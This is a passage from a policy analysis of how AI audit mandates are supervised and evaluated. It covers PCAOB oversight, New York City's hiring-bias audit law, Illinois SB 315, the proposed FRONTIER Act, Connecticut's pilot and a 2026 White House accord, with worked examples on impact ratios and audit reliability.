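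The EU now requires surprise visits to manufacturers of such devices at least once every five years, and its authorities check notified bodies more closely. Langenbucher recommends the notified-body system as a model for accrediting AI assessors and keeping them independent. The stricter version may well be a good model, but PIP held a certificate from an officially designated body throughout the fraud, so designation alone gives little protection.

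### The PCAOB in 2026

The PCAOB itself has come under pressure. In 2025 the House voted to abolish it as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate removed the clause. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* reports that Logothetis, the new chairman, is a retired EY auditor and the first permanent chairman with experience of auditing public companies. His background should help the board understand audit work, but it also calls for care when EY's results are in dispute.

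The SEC cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362 million. It also cut the fee that companies and brokers pay by 18.4% and the PCAOB chairman's salary by 52%, CFO Dive reports. SEC chairman Paul Atkins described the cuts as a check on the board's power over audit firms and on the risk of excessive burdens (CFO Brew, 2026). In August the PCAOB announced that it would close its investor advocate's office (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026). It has also proposed dropping a rule that requires the largest firms to employ an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*), and has restricted the naming of audit clients in settled cases (Gibson Dunn, *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update, Q2 2026*, 2026).

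PCAOB enforcement fell in 2025, but the figures are weak evidence about the board's current leadership. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* counts 37 actions in 2025, down from 51, and penalties of $17.6 million, down from $35.5 million. A single $25 million fine on KPMG's Dutch firm made up most of the 2024 total, and the 2025 penalties were still above the average for the previous five years. Most of the 2025 cases also ended before the previous chair, Erica Williams, left under pressure that July, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). In November 2026 the board set up five enforcement units, including one for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI, as Bramwell (2026) reported in *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*. The cases these units bring will be better evidence of the current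 leadership's approach than the units' names.

The Big Four's deficiency rate fell from 20% to 8% in one year, which has also raised suspicion. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, calculates that the recent trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%, and puts the odds of so large a fall by chance at 1 in 14,000. Firms see a draft of each report, have 30 days to contest it with the board, and can then appeal to the SEC. The article suggests that the board or the SEC may have removed findings that the staff had proposed, but says this is speculation.

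The rate could also have fallen because the inspectors changed which audits they selected. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, and preliminary results in 2025 had already pointed to an improvement. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because the law keeps the drafts and the firms' objections secret. The board could remove much of the doubt by publishing how many findings it dropped or changed after a firm objected, without naming any client.

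Logothetis also wants inspectors to concentrate on each firm's system of quality control and use individual audits to test whether it works. Andersen is a good argument for this approach, since its headquarters failed to control the partner. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that inspectors would partly rely on firms' internal assessments to decide where to look. Inspectors who rely on a firm's paperwork may miss its worst audits. Logothetis promises to keep a baseline of ordinary file reviews and to make the choice of files unpredictable, and the number of files opened each year will show whether that happens.

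### Why AI assessors are harder to supervise

A PCAOB inspector can compare an audit with detailed auditing standards, and the client's accounts with detailed accounting rules. Nobody has written the equivalent for frontier AI. If an assessor spends three weeks looking for dangerous abilities and finds none, an inspector has no agreed way to judge whether three weeks was enough. Langenbucher describes AI review as a field still in flux, unlike rule-bound financial audit. For similar reasons, she doubts that strict liability, once proposed for financial gatekeepers, would suit AI assessors.

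Supervision can start before the criteria are settled, but only with simpler questions. An inspector can check whether the assessor ran the tests described in the report, examined the version it names, disclosed the limits on its access and kept its conclusions when the developer objected. These checks would catch invented or softened findings, but not an honest assessor who ran the wrong tests. A supervisor would make that failure more common by turning today's methods into fixed rules too early.

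Financial auditors can also get evidence from outsiders. A bank can confirm how much cash a company has, and if the company goes bankrupt, investigators will compare its accounts with what it actually had. AI assessors have less of this evidence, because a bank can't confirm what a developer's model can do, and a dangerous ability may stay hidden for years. Audit committees are also a weaker safeguard for AI. Their members represent shareholders, who are the main people to lose money when accounts are false. But the people an unsafe model could hurt are mostly outside the company, and shareholders may profit from an early release.

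An accounting firm's experience in financial audit does not bring its AI assessments under the same supervision. The PCAOB inspects audits of public companies and brokers, so its inspectors would not normally see the firm's work on an AI model. California's partial exemption for licensed accountants relies on the profession's own standards and the state accountancy board, which is closer to how audits of U.S. public companies were supervised before 2002.

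### What to check

The supervisor should be able to choose an assessor's file without warning and read all the working papers in it, including the developer's confidential material. If a bill protects trade secrets without an exception for the supervisor, the supervisor will see only summaries. Assessors should also have to keep their files for several years.

**Sanctions in use.** A supervisor's enforcement record is better evidence of how it supervises than the powers listed in its statute. The record should show how many assessors it has fined, suspended or barred, how large they were, and how long the cases took. The PCAOB's total penalties in 2025 were less than 2% of what EY says it invested in audit quality, so fines alone are unlikely to have driven that spending. The threat of publicity may be a stronger incentive. The board keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private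 for 12 months and publishes them if the firm has not fixed the problems, as it did with two reports in September (*PCAOB Posts One New Inspection Report and Two Expanded Reports*, 2026). The PCAOB's *Looking to the Future* describes firms' wish to keep these criticisms private as one of the main incentives that inspections create.

**Funding.** If assessors can withhold the supervisor's funding, as the AICPA did in 2000, the supervisor can inspect only what they allow. A compulsory fee on developers removes that power, but the budget can still be cut. The PCAOB is funded by a similar fee and still lost almost a tenth of its budget. A bill can set a minimum budget, or tie the budget to the number of audits, so that cutting it requires a public vote.

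The supervisor should publish each assessor's results under the assessor's name, with the number of files inspected, how it chose them and how serious each failing was. It should also report how many findings it changed after an assessor objected. With only six developers, readers may guess which client a finding concerns, and developers will use this to argue for secrecy. Delaying publication until the developer has fixed a dangerous flaw would address most of that concern.

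## How to tell after enactment whether the audits work: New York City's hiring law

Well-supervised assessors can still produce audits that change nothing, so legislators should also check what happens once a mandate is in force. New York City's Local Law 144, the first law anywhere to require published bias audits of commercial hiring software, has the longest record to examine. It took effect on July 5, 2023, and several research teams and a state auditor have since studied the results.

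The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use certain software to screen job candidates or employees seeking promotion. They must have an independent auditor test the software every year, post a summary of the results online, and notify candidates that they use it. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

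### How the impact ratio works

The audit compares the tool's results for men and women, for racial groups, and for combinations of sex and race. If the tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each group that it selects, then divides each share by the highest one to get that group's impact ratio. Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply, and the tool advances 200 men and 105 women. The selection rates are 50% and 35%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.35/0.50, or 0.7.

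Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.2 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This can hide a large gap in who gets interviewed. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 260 men and 240 women score above the median. Women's rate divided by men's is 0.92, and the law requires only this ratio. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers, and 70 of them are men, 14% of men and 6% of women get an interview, a ratio of 0.43.

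### What the audit leaves out

The audit doesn't cover age, disability or pregnancy, and it doesn't check whether the tool picks people who can do the job. It also leaves out the human recruiters and other software that may affect the outcome. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) adds that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

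*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of the published audits, points out that an auditor may pool data from several employers, so a company can post an audit that contains little or none of its own data. When real data is scarce, the auditor may use test data instead, and some audits used scores from a random-number function. With enough invented applicants, random scores will give every group a ratio close to 1, however biased the real tool is.

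Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the auditor leaves them out of the ratios. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives the women a ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, it selected 45 of 150 women, and the true ratio is 0.6. If it selected all 50 instead, the true ratio is 1.27.

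Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, and the figure falls to 28% if they have the same mix of groups as the others. Even so, 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants, and in several the missing applicants outnumbered the rest.

Audit vendors have criticized the test too. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe problems with the test's metrics and data requirements that they encountered while building software to automate the audits. Both work for Eticas, the audit firm that supported California's SB 813, so they have an interest in selling a broader test, but independent researchers found similar problems.

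### How the rules narrowed the law

The original 2020 bill would have stopped companies from selling hiring tools without a recent bias audit. The version the City Council passed in 2021 put the duty on employers instead. It covered tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring, and left the department to write the detailed rules.

The department's final rules, from April 2023, cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a recruiter's. An earlier draft also covered tools used to "modify" such conclusions. A score that moved a candidate from fifth place to second on a recruiter's list could have triggered an audit under that draft, but may not under the final rules.

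Business groups wanted a narrow definition of the tools covered. The Business Software Alliance also objected to compulsory outside audits, arguing that auditors had no settled standards, as it later did against California's AB 1405. Civil rights groups wanted the rules to cover more tools and more kinds of discrimination. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) analyzed the public comments and interviewed 16 people who worked in or studied the new audit market. According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary of that study, industry lobbying influenced both the definition of a covered tool and the decision to look only at race and sex.

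Audit firms had their own requests, including clear rules on who counts as independent. The first draft could have let an employer's own staff do the audit if they had not built or used the tool. The final rules exclude anyone who works for the employer or the tool's vendor, which is a sensible safeguard but also brought outside firms more business. Researchers at Holistic AI, an audit firm, criticized the formulas for scoring tools and proposed alternatives that took account of employers' actual cutoff scores, but the city kept using the median score instead.

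The vendors thus got a requirement that employers hire outside auditors, but employers got a definition that lets many of them avoid it. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues could find only 44 audit reports by 11 auditors. Three firms, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, had produced more than half of the reports.

### Why a missing audit may be legal

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as a job applicant would, for up to 30 minutes each. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13, with 11 employers posting both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. Most employers in the sample hire Cornell University graduates, so the results may not apply to employers such as restaurants or warehouses.

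More than 5% of these employers may have obeyed the law. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and they may have been right. Suppose two banks use the same tool to score applications. One gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and gives an interview and work experience 30% each. The other weights all three equally and never lets the score overrule its recruiters. Only the first bank needs an audit, but an applicant who looks at the two websites can't tell why only one has an audit.

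Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit breaks the law. The employer may use no hiring software, consider its software exempt, still be looking for an auditor, or have hidden a bad result. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes employers' discretion over whether the law covers them as "unfettered". That slightly overstates it, because an employer that misapplies the three criteria still breaks the law, though the law can't be enforced unless someone finds out.

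Employers with bad results also have a financial reason to keep them private. The fines for one continuing violation total at most $547,500 a year, while a low ratio on a public website could help applicants or the federal government sue for discrimination. If posting the audit adds a 3% chance of a $20 million loss, it costs the employer $600,000 on average, which is more than the maximum fines for a year. The chance of any fine has also been very small.

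### What the published audits found

Wright and colleagues found 386 impact ratios in 13 reports, and only nine were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* said that many hiring tools, possibly most, fell below 0.8, and several had clients that paid for an audit and then did not post it. One employer had removed an audit with low ratios from its website before the students began their search. This is what we would expect if employers hid bad results, but it doesn't prove that they did.

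Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the 116 audits in their larger collection had at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier finding than it seems to, because Wright and colleagues' reports contained about 30 ratios each. If every ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about half the reports would have at least one low ratio. Anyone who quotes a failure rate should therefore say whether it is a share of ratios or of audits.

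Some low ratios are also due to chance. If the most successful group has a selection rate of 50% and a tool selects four of ten applicants from a small group, the small group's ratio is 0.8. If the tool selects one fewer, the ratio falls to 0.6. The rules let auditors omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which avoids this problem but leaves those groups unchecked. Wright and colleagues found that auditors had omitted a fifth of the ratios under this rule, mostly for Indigenous groups.

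Job applicants may think an audit proves more than it does. *Understanding Your Assessment*, pymetrics' summary for people who take its hiring test, says the annual audit "ensures that our hiring tools are legally compliant". An audit can satisfy Local Law 144, but it can't establish that a tool complies with every law against discrimination.

### What the city missed

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring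 tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department that enforces the law.

Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 problems concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the public posting. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. The city had taken the 32 companies from researchers' lists of employers that had already posted audits, so its review could not have found an employer that ignored the law completely.

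The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to research why it received so few complaints, to set up ways of finding violations without relying on them, or to fully investigate the 17 potential problems. Because the department relies on complaints and its hotline loses most of them, it would see little evidence of violations even if there were many.

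The law's wording may also have contributed. Wright and colleagues say the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller concluded that it allows proactive enforcement. A new mandate should state that the regulator may demand records without first receiving a complaint.

Enforcement may now become stricter. Samuel Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became head of the department in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money, more staff and a new research and data analysis division, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine wanted to enforce existing laws against AI companies. The City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a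 study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees.

Connecticut has a new statute that draws on the New York law. According to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), the statute takes effect in October 2027 and requires employers to notify people about hiring tools, but it omits the New York law's central requirement, bias audits.

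### Indicators for any mandate

New York's experience suggests six things to measure after any AI audit law takes effect.

| Indicator | Warning sign | New York's record |
|---|---|---|
| Share of covered companies with an audit | It is low, or nobody can calculate it | Nobody knows how many employers the law covers |
| Share of adverse findings | Almost none | 9 of 386 ratios below 0.8 in one study, and 53% of audits with at least one in another |
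| Results near the threshold | Many just above it and few just below | No back-checks to show whether high ratios are genuine |
| Disagreement on back-checks | The second check finds far more problems | One problem in the city's review, at least 17 in the Comptroller's |
| Changes after an audit | No record of any | The law requires none, though one employer said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs |
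| Incidents at certified companies | As many as at other companies | No reliable list of covered employers to compare |

A regulator needs to know which companies should have an audit before it can calculate the share that do. It could make every large employer file a short statement that lists its hiring tools and explains why any of them are exempt. Wright and colleagues would go further and cover every tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. That would remove most of the guesswork, but it would also require audits of some tools that hardly affect decisions.

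Results around a threshold can help distinguish hidden audits from altered ones. Suppose honest reporting would produce 30 ratios between 0.75 and 0.80 and 30 between 0.80 and 0.85. The public might see three in the lower range and 30 in the upper one if employers hide most of the low results, but three and 57 if auditors raise most of them above 0.80. Pollution readings in Gujarat bunched below the legal limit in a similar way. But bunching can also occur when a developer legitimately improves its tool just enough to pass, so the regulator needs back-checks before it accuses anyone.

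A back-check should repeat the measurement. The Comptroller's staff mainly reviewed what companies had published, which can reveal a missing table or an auditor with a conflict of interest. Checking whether a reported ratio is correct would require recalculating it from the applicants' records or running the same version of the tool on the same applications.

If the law required it, employers could easily report each problem the auditor found, what they did about it and the result of a retest. New York's audits seldom allow even a simple comparison between years. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of the 2024 reports used data from the same period as the earlier ones. Without a version number for the tool, a reader can't tell whether a better ratio came from a better tool or a different group of applicants. An employer might also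 report no changes because its tool was already fair, which back-checks could confirm.

To compare incident counts fairly, the regulator should look at complaints per applicant among companies with the same duty to notify people. A company that processes a million applications will receive more complaints than one that processes a thousand, and applicants who get a notice about a hiring tool are more likely to complain about it. If certified companies do no better than uncertified ones, or do worse, as websites with TRUSTe's privacy seal did, the regulator should change the test.

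### What a pass tells you

How reliable a pass is depends on how common unsafe systems are and how many of them the audit catches. Let u be the share of systems that are unsafe, m the share of unsafe systems that pass, and s the share of safe systems that pass. The share of passing systems that are unsafe is then um/(um + (1 − u)s).

The table applies this formula to 1,000 systems in three hypothetical markets. In each one, 99% of safe systems pass.

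| | Weak audit, 20% of systems unsafe | Strong audit, 20% unsafe | Strong audit, 1% unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe systems that pass | 190 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 3 of 10 |
| Safe systems that pass | 792 of 800 | 792 of 800 | 980 of 990 |
| Overall pass rate | 98% | 85% | 98% |
| Share of certified systems that are unsafe | 19% | 7% | 0.3% |

Without an audit, 20% of systems would be unsafe. The weak audit barely improves on this because it passes 95% of unsafe systems. The strong audit passes only 30% of them, which cuts the unsafe share of certified systems to 7%. Audit shopping would undo about half of that gain. If every developer could take the strong audit three times, with independent results, and publish only the best one, about 14% of certified systems would be unsafe.

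A 98% pass rate could come from either the weak audit in the first market or the strong audit in the third, so the pass rate can't show whether an audit works. A regulator can find out with back-checks, which means carefully retesting certified systems chosen at random. If it retested 100, it would find about 19 unsafe ones in the first market and usually none in the third.

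## How the AI audit rules of 2026 measure up

Most of the AI audit rules of 2026 have not yet produced results that can be retested. Illinois will not require audits until 2028, the EU has postponed its main assessment duties to late 2027 and 2028, and the federal FRONTIER Act is still a bill. For now, the best evidence is the wording of each rule, which shows what the assessor must test, who hires and supervises the assessor, and what happens after a bad report.

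### Illinois SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. DLA Piper (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI models, though the audits examine the developer more than its models. The audit requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). From January 1, 2028, each must retain an independent third-party auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the developer has met its obligations under the law and assesses its internal controls for compliance.

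The main obligation is to publish and follow a frontier AI framework that sets out how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework must cover safeguards, internal governance, outside evaluations and the risks of the developer's own use of its models, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

The audit therefore tests mainly whether a developer keeps its own promises. Suppose one developer promises 20 tests for dangerous abilities and runs 19 of them, while another promises five and runs all five. An auditor would find a deviation only at the first developer, although that developer knows much more about its model. The law limits how little a developer can promise by requiring the framework to address every subject on the list, but a developer can address a subject with a poor test.

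Supporters of the bill described it similarly. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that backed SB 315, says in *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* that an auditor would check whether AI labs "in fact adhere to their safety commitments". This check would be useful because outsiders currently have little chance of finding out if a developer skips a promised test to meet a release date. But confirming that the developer ran the test does not show that the model is safe.

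The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and best practices. The phrase has a precise meaning in financial auditing, where the AICPA publishes standards under that name, but nobody has written an equivalent for frontier models. If the state reads the phrase in its financial sense, it will favor accounting firms, which already work under those standards. Under a looser reading, the first few auditors will largely define "generally accepted" through their own practices.

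Wisor said people broadly expected that developers could hire the Big Four accounting firms. The law requires auditors to have technical expertise in frontier model safety, so those firms would probably need to recruit specialists or work with an evaluator. Legal summaries of the law don't describe a body that licenses the auditors or inspects their files.

Developers must publish a summary of each audit and a redacted report, which gives the public more information than a typical SOC 2 examination does. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a thorough audit costs $3 million, a developer could save money by skipping its first one, unless the attorney general found more than one violation. Bad publicity is probably a greater threat than the fine, and it depends on how much the developer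 redacts.

Illinois could do most to prevent audits that are only for show by having the auditor repeat a sample of the developer's tests for dangerous abilities, run some tests of its own, and publish whether the results agreed. A developer with a weak framework could then no longer get a clean report just by following that framework.

### The clause that New York dropped

An early version of New York's RAISE Act would similarly have required large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance, but legislators removed the clause before the act took its final form. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the amended act with California's law on frontier models because both mainly require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. Developers write these disclosures themselves, so readers have to trust the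 developers.

Illinois kept its audit clause despite opposition from trade groups. *Illinois SB 315 frontier AI audits* reports that NetChoice, an association of internet companies, testified that the bill created "an impossible compliance burden" because frontier audits had no recognized standards, certified auditors or established methods. Opponents also worried that developers would have to reveal secrets to outsiders and that auditors would make subjective judgments without federal guidelines.

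*Illinois passes landmark AI safety bill requiring audits of AI companies* reports that legislators amended the bill to clarify who could be an auditor, add protection for proprietary information and refine what they expected of an audit. These changes respond to the objections about auditors and secrecy. Legislators also removed any right for individuals to sue under the law. That change is unrelated to the missing standards, and it leaves enforcement to one public office that may have other priorities.

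NetChoice was right about the missing standards, but "impossible" was too strong. Assessors have some time to prepare, since the first audits come 18 months after the signing. Even without a national standard, an auditor can check whether a developer ran a test it promised. Judging whether it was the right test is much harder, but SB 315 mostly doesn't require the auditor to do that.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which would both have to buy audits, supported the bill. This weakened the opposition, but one successful bill is not enough evidence to conclude that their support decided the vote.

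Developers may have supported the audit requirement because they think outside checks are needed. A $3 million audit would also cost even a developer just above the revenue threshold only 0.6% of its revenue. The requirement is among the easiest a legislature could impose for developers to accept, since the developer writes the framework, picks the auditor and pays the bill. A better test of their support for audits would be whether they also back a law that lets someone else choose the auditor.

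### The FRONTIER Act's two audits

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026, with three Democrats among its six sponsors. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and it had gone no further by early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

Summaries of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) disagree about which companies it covers, so the table takes the thresholds from the bill's text. To be covered, a company must have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. It must also pass both the revenue and the spending threshold, counted over the previous 36 months together with its affiliates.

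| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Question for the assessor | Does the developer follow its own framework? | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? |
| Who may do it | Any competent third party without a financial interest | An IVO with a federal license |
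| How often | Every year | At least every six months |

The lower threshold would cover companies that the Illinois law misses. A startup that earns $20 million a year and spends $400 million a year on AI would need the federal compliance audit, because over three years it has $60 million of revenue and $1.2 billion of spending. Under the Illinois law, it could earn $500 million a year and still not need one. Counting spending makes sense if the aim is to reduce danger, because a model's abilities depend more on what the developer spent than on what it has sold.

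### The compliance audit

The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit closely resembles the one in Illinois. A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and may not make payment depend on the results. The bill doesn't define "financial interest". The term clearly covers shares, but a developer could argue that it doesn't cover a separate consulting contract. The bill also leaves auditors with the usual reason for leniency, which is the hope of being hired again the next year.

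The auditor gets access to staff, systems and unredacted records, but the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to read material on the developer's premises and leave it there. These rules could protect important secrets, but they could also leave so little in the audit file that an inspector would have trouble checking later whether the auditor had done the work.

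The bill is also unclear about whether the government gets the full audit report or a redacted one. One clause gives the Commerce Department's new under secretary for AI security, and the attorney general, access to a redacted copy. Another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the under secretary the unredacted version. Congress should add a sentence to settle this before developers' lawyers choose the reading they prefer.

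### The licensed assessors

The IVO assessment goes further than anything in the Illinois law because the IVO must judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. It covers models the developer uses only internally as well as those it releases. The IVO must send its report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to suppress a finding. If new information overturns an earlier favorable finding, the IVO must say so within seven days. This is close to Brundage and colleagues' recommendation that findings expire once their assumptions no longer hold.

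The weak point is the definition of "adequate." Safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer expects a model to bring $100 billion of benefits, and the model has a 5% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $50 billion, so the model passes. A $10 million safeguard that cut the chance of disaster to 1% would prevent $40 billion of expected harm, but the model passes without it.

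A generous forecast of benefits would lower the standard further, and the developer is the most likely source of that forecast. An IVO would need expertise in economics as well as in dangerous abilities. Regulations could add firmer minimum requirements, and the bill requires the under secretary to write some for assessments, but it leaves the definition unchanged.

After a bad report, the developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or plans to do, and the IVO then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. A developer that fails to respond risks a fine of up to $1 million a day. The bill sets no such fine for a developer that responds by refusing to fix the problem, although regulations could make some repairs compulsory. If the danger is imminent, the IVO must refer it within 72 hours to the secretary of commerce, who can suspend the model. For problems that are serious but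 not imminent, much would depend on publicity and on those regulations.

The under secretary could also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. This amounts to a back-check, which few audit laws mention. But the bill makes it optional and doesn't require a different IVO to do it, so the original IVO could be asked to repeat its own test, with a strong incentive to get the same answer.

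### What an IVO has to lose

The under secretary must revoke an IVO's license if it seriously departs from its approved plan, loses its independence, or approves models whose safeguards turn out to be inadequate. In the last case, an IVO can keep its license by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended a repair that the developer failed to make. This gives IVOs a strong reason to put problems in writing, but it may also encourage them to protect themselves by listing every conceivable problem, which would make the serious ones harder to spot.

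The bill removes nearly all other penalties. Nobody could sue an IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's willful misconduct, and the plaintiff would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $1 billion of property could not sue even if the IVO had lied. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations but sets no fine for doing so. Other laws against false statements to the government would still apply.

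The threat of losing its license may not deter an IVO enough to replace those penalties, because the market is so small that an IVO caught hiding a flaw has few other clients to lose. Unlike this immunity, which leaves small assessors with almost nothing to lose except the license, a cap on damages would protect them while still holding them liable for part of the harm.

The bill requires IVOs to show their independence "from the artificial intelligence industry" and to report their funding sources. Yet developers would choose them and pay their fees, so every IVO would depend on that industry for income. The under secretary would have 180 days to write conflict-of-interest rules that address this dependence.

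Obernolte's bill accounts for the shortage of assessors. The duty to hire an IVO would start one year after the government licenses the first one with room for a client, and IVOs could subcontract work to specialists. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on how many IVOs exist, how independent they are, whether they can meet demand and what keeps newcomers out.

A year may still be too short. Suppose six developers need an IVO and the only one with a license can handle two. The other four could each face fines of up to $365 million a year, so they might offer far more than the work costs. The bill doesn't let the under secretary avoid this by delaying the duty until several IVOs can compete. It would be better to base the start of the one-year period on the combined capacity of all licensed IVOs.

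Of these possible amendments, having the under secretary assign IVOs to developers is the most likely to prevent audits done only for show. The government would already have a list of licensed assessors and a record of what each can do. Assignment would make an assessor's license more valuable to it than any client's goodwill, which would make the bill's other provisions work better.

The bill would also stop states from requiring their own catastrophic-risk audits of developers, so the Illinois audits would probably end. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, so New York City's hiring law should survive. If Congress passed the ban on state audits but weakened the federal ones during negotiations, developers would face less checking than they do now.

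### Connecticut's advantage in court

Connecticut's pilot program rewards companies that pass an audit instead of punishing those without one. The state may approve up to five IVOs, and a company certified by one of them gains an advantage if it is sued.

Such an advantage can be worth more than the fee even if the assessor does very little. Suppose a company faces a $40 million claim and has a 50% chance of losing. If a certificate cuts that chance to 30%, it is worth $8 million to the company. An IVO could charge $1 million for a quick look at some documents and still have satisfied customers. A careless certificate would hurt the victims, who have no say in choosing the IVO.

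The advantage also affects which companies apply. Those that expect lawsuits have the most to gain, so the certified group may be riskier than average from the start, as websites with TRUSTe's seal may have been. A simple comparison with other companies could therefore mislead. If more companies apply than the IVOs can handle, Connecticut could choose among them at random and later compare those chosen with those turned away to test whether the audits work.

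The limit of five IVOs protects the first ones from competition, the kind of barrier to entry Stigler described. In a pilot, though, the limit is useful because a small agency can examine the work of five assessors much more closely than that of fifty.

To keep companies from using certificates as easy protection against lawsuits, courts should give a certificate weight only for the danger, the use and the version of the system that the IVO tested. If the IVO tested a chatbot for dangerous medical advice, the certificate should not help the company in a lawsuit over leaked private messages.

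### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord describes four layers of protection: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside assessor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the others.

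The outside assessor's task is narrower than much of the publicity suggests. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the accord, under which the assessor examines whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports a White House statement of December 3 that companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor could competently check whether controls operate as intended without learning whether those controls are good enough to make a model safe.

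The December deadlines also come in an odd order. Companies must hire their auditors by December 31 but have until January 31 to set minimum internal standards for their controls, so they will be negotiating audit contracts before the standards to be audited against may exist. The board committees will also aim to meet by January 31, when an auditor hired at the deadline will have had one month to work. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

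Neither the accord nor the deadlines set qualifications for auditors. Desai observes that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigor. Under the accord, the results go to the board committee, not to the public. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so the auditors' customers will help decide what a good audit is.

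The accord may still matter a good deal to the firms that win these six contracts. It says its measures might eventually become law, and auditors must show competence under both the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act. A firm that has already audited a frontier developer will find that easy. Its rivals would have to rely on other evidence, such as their own tests of frontier models or, under the FRONTIER Act, experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

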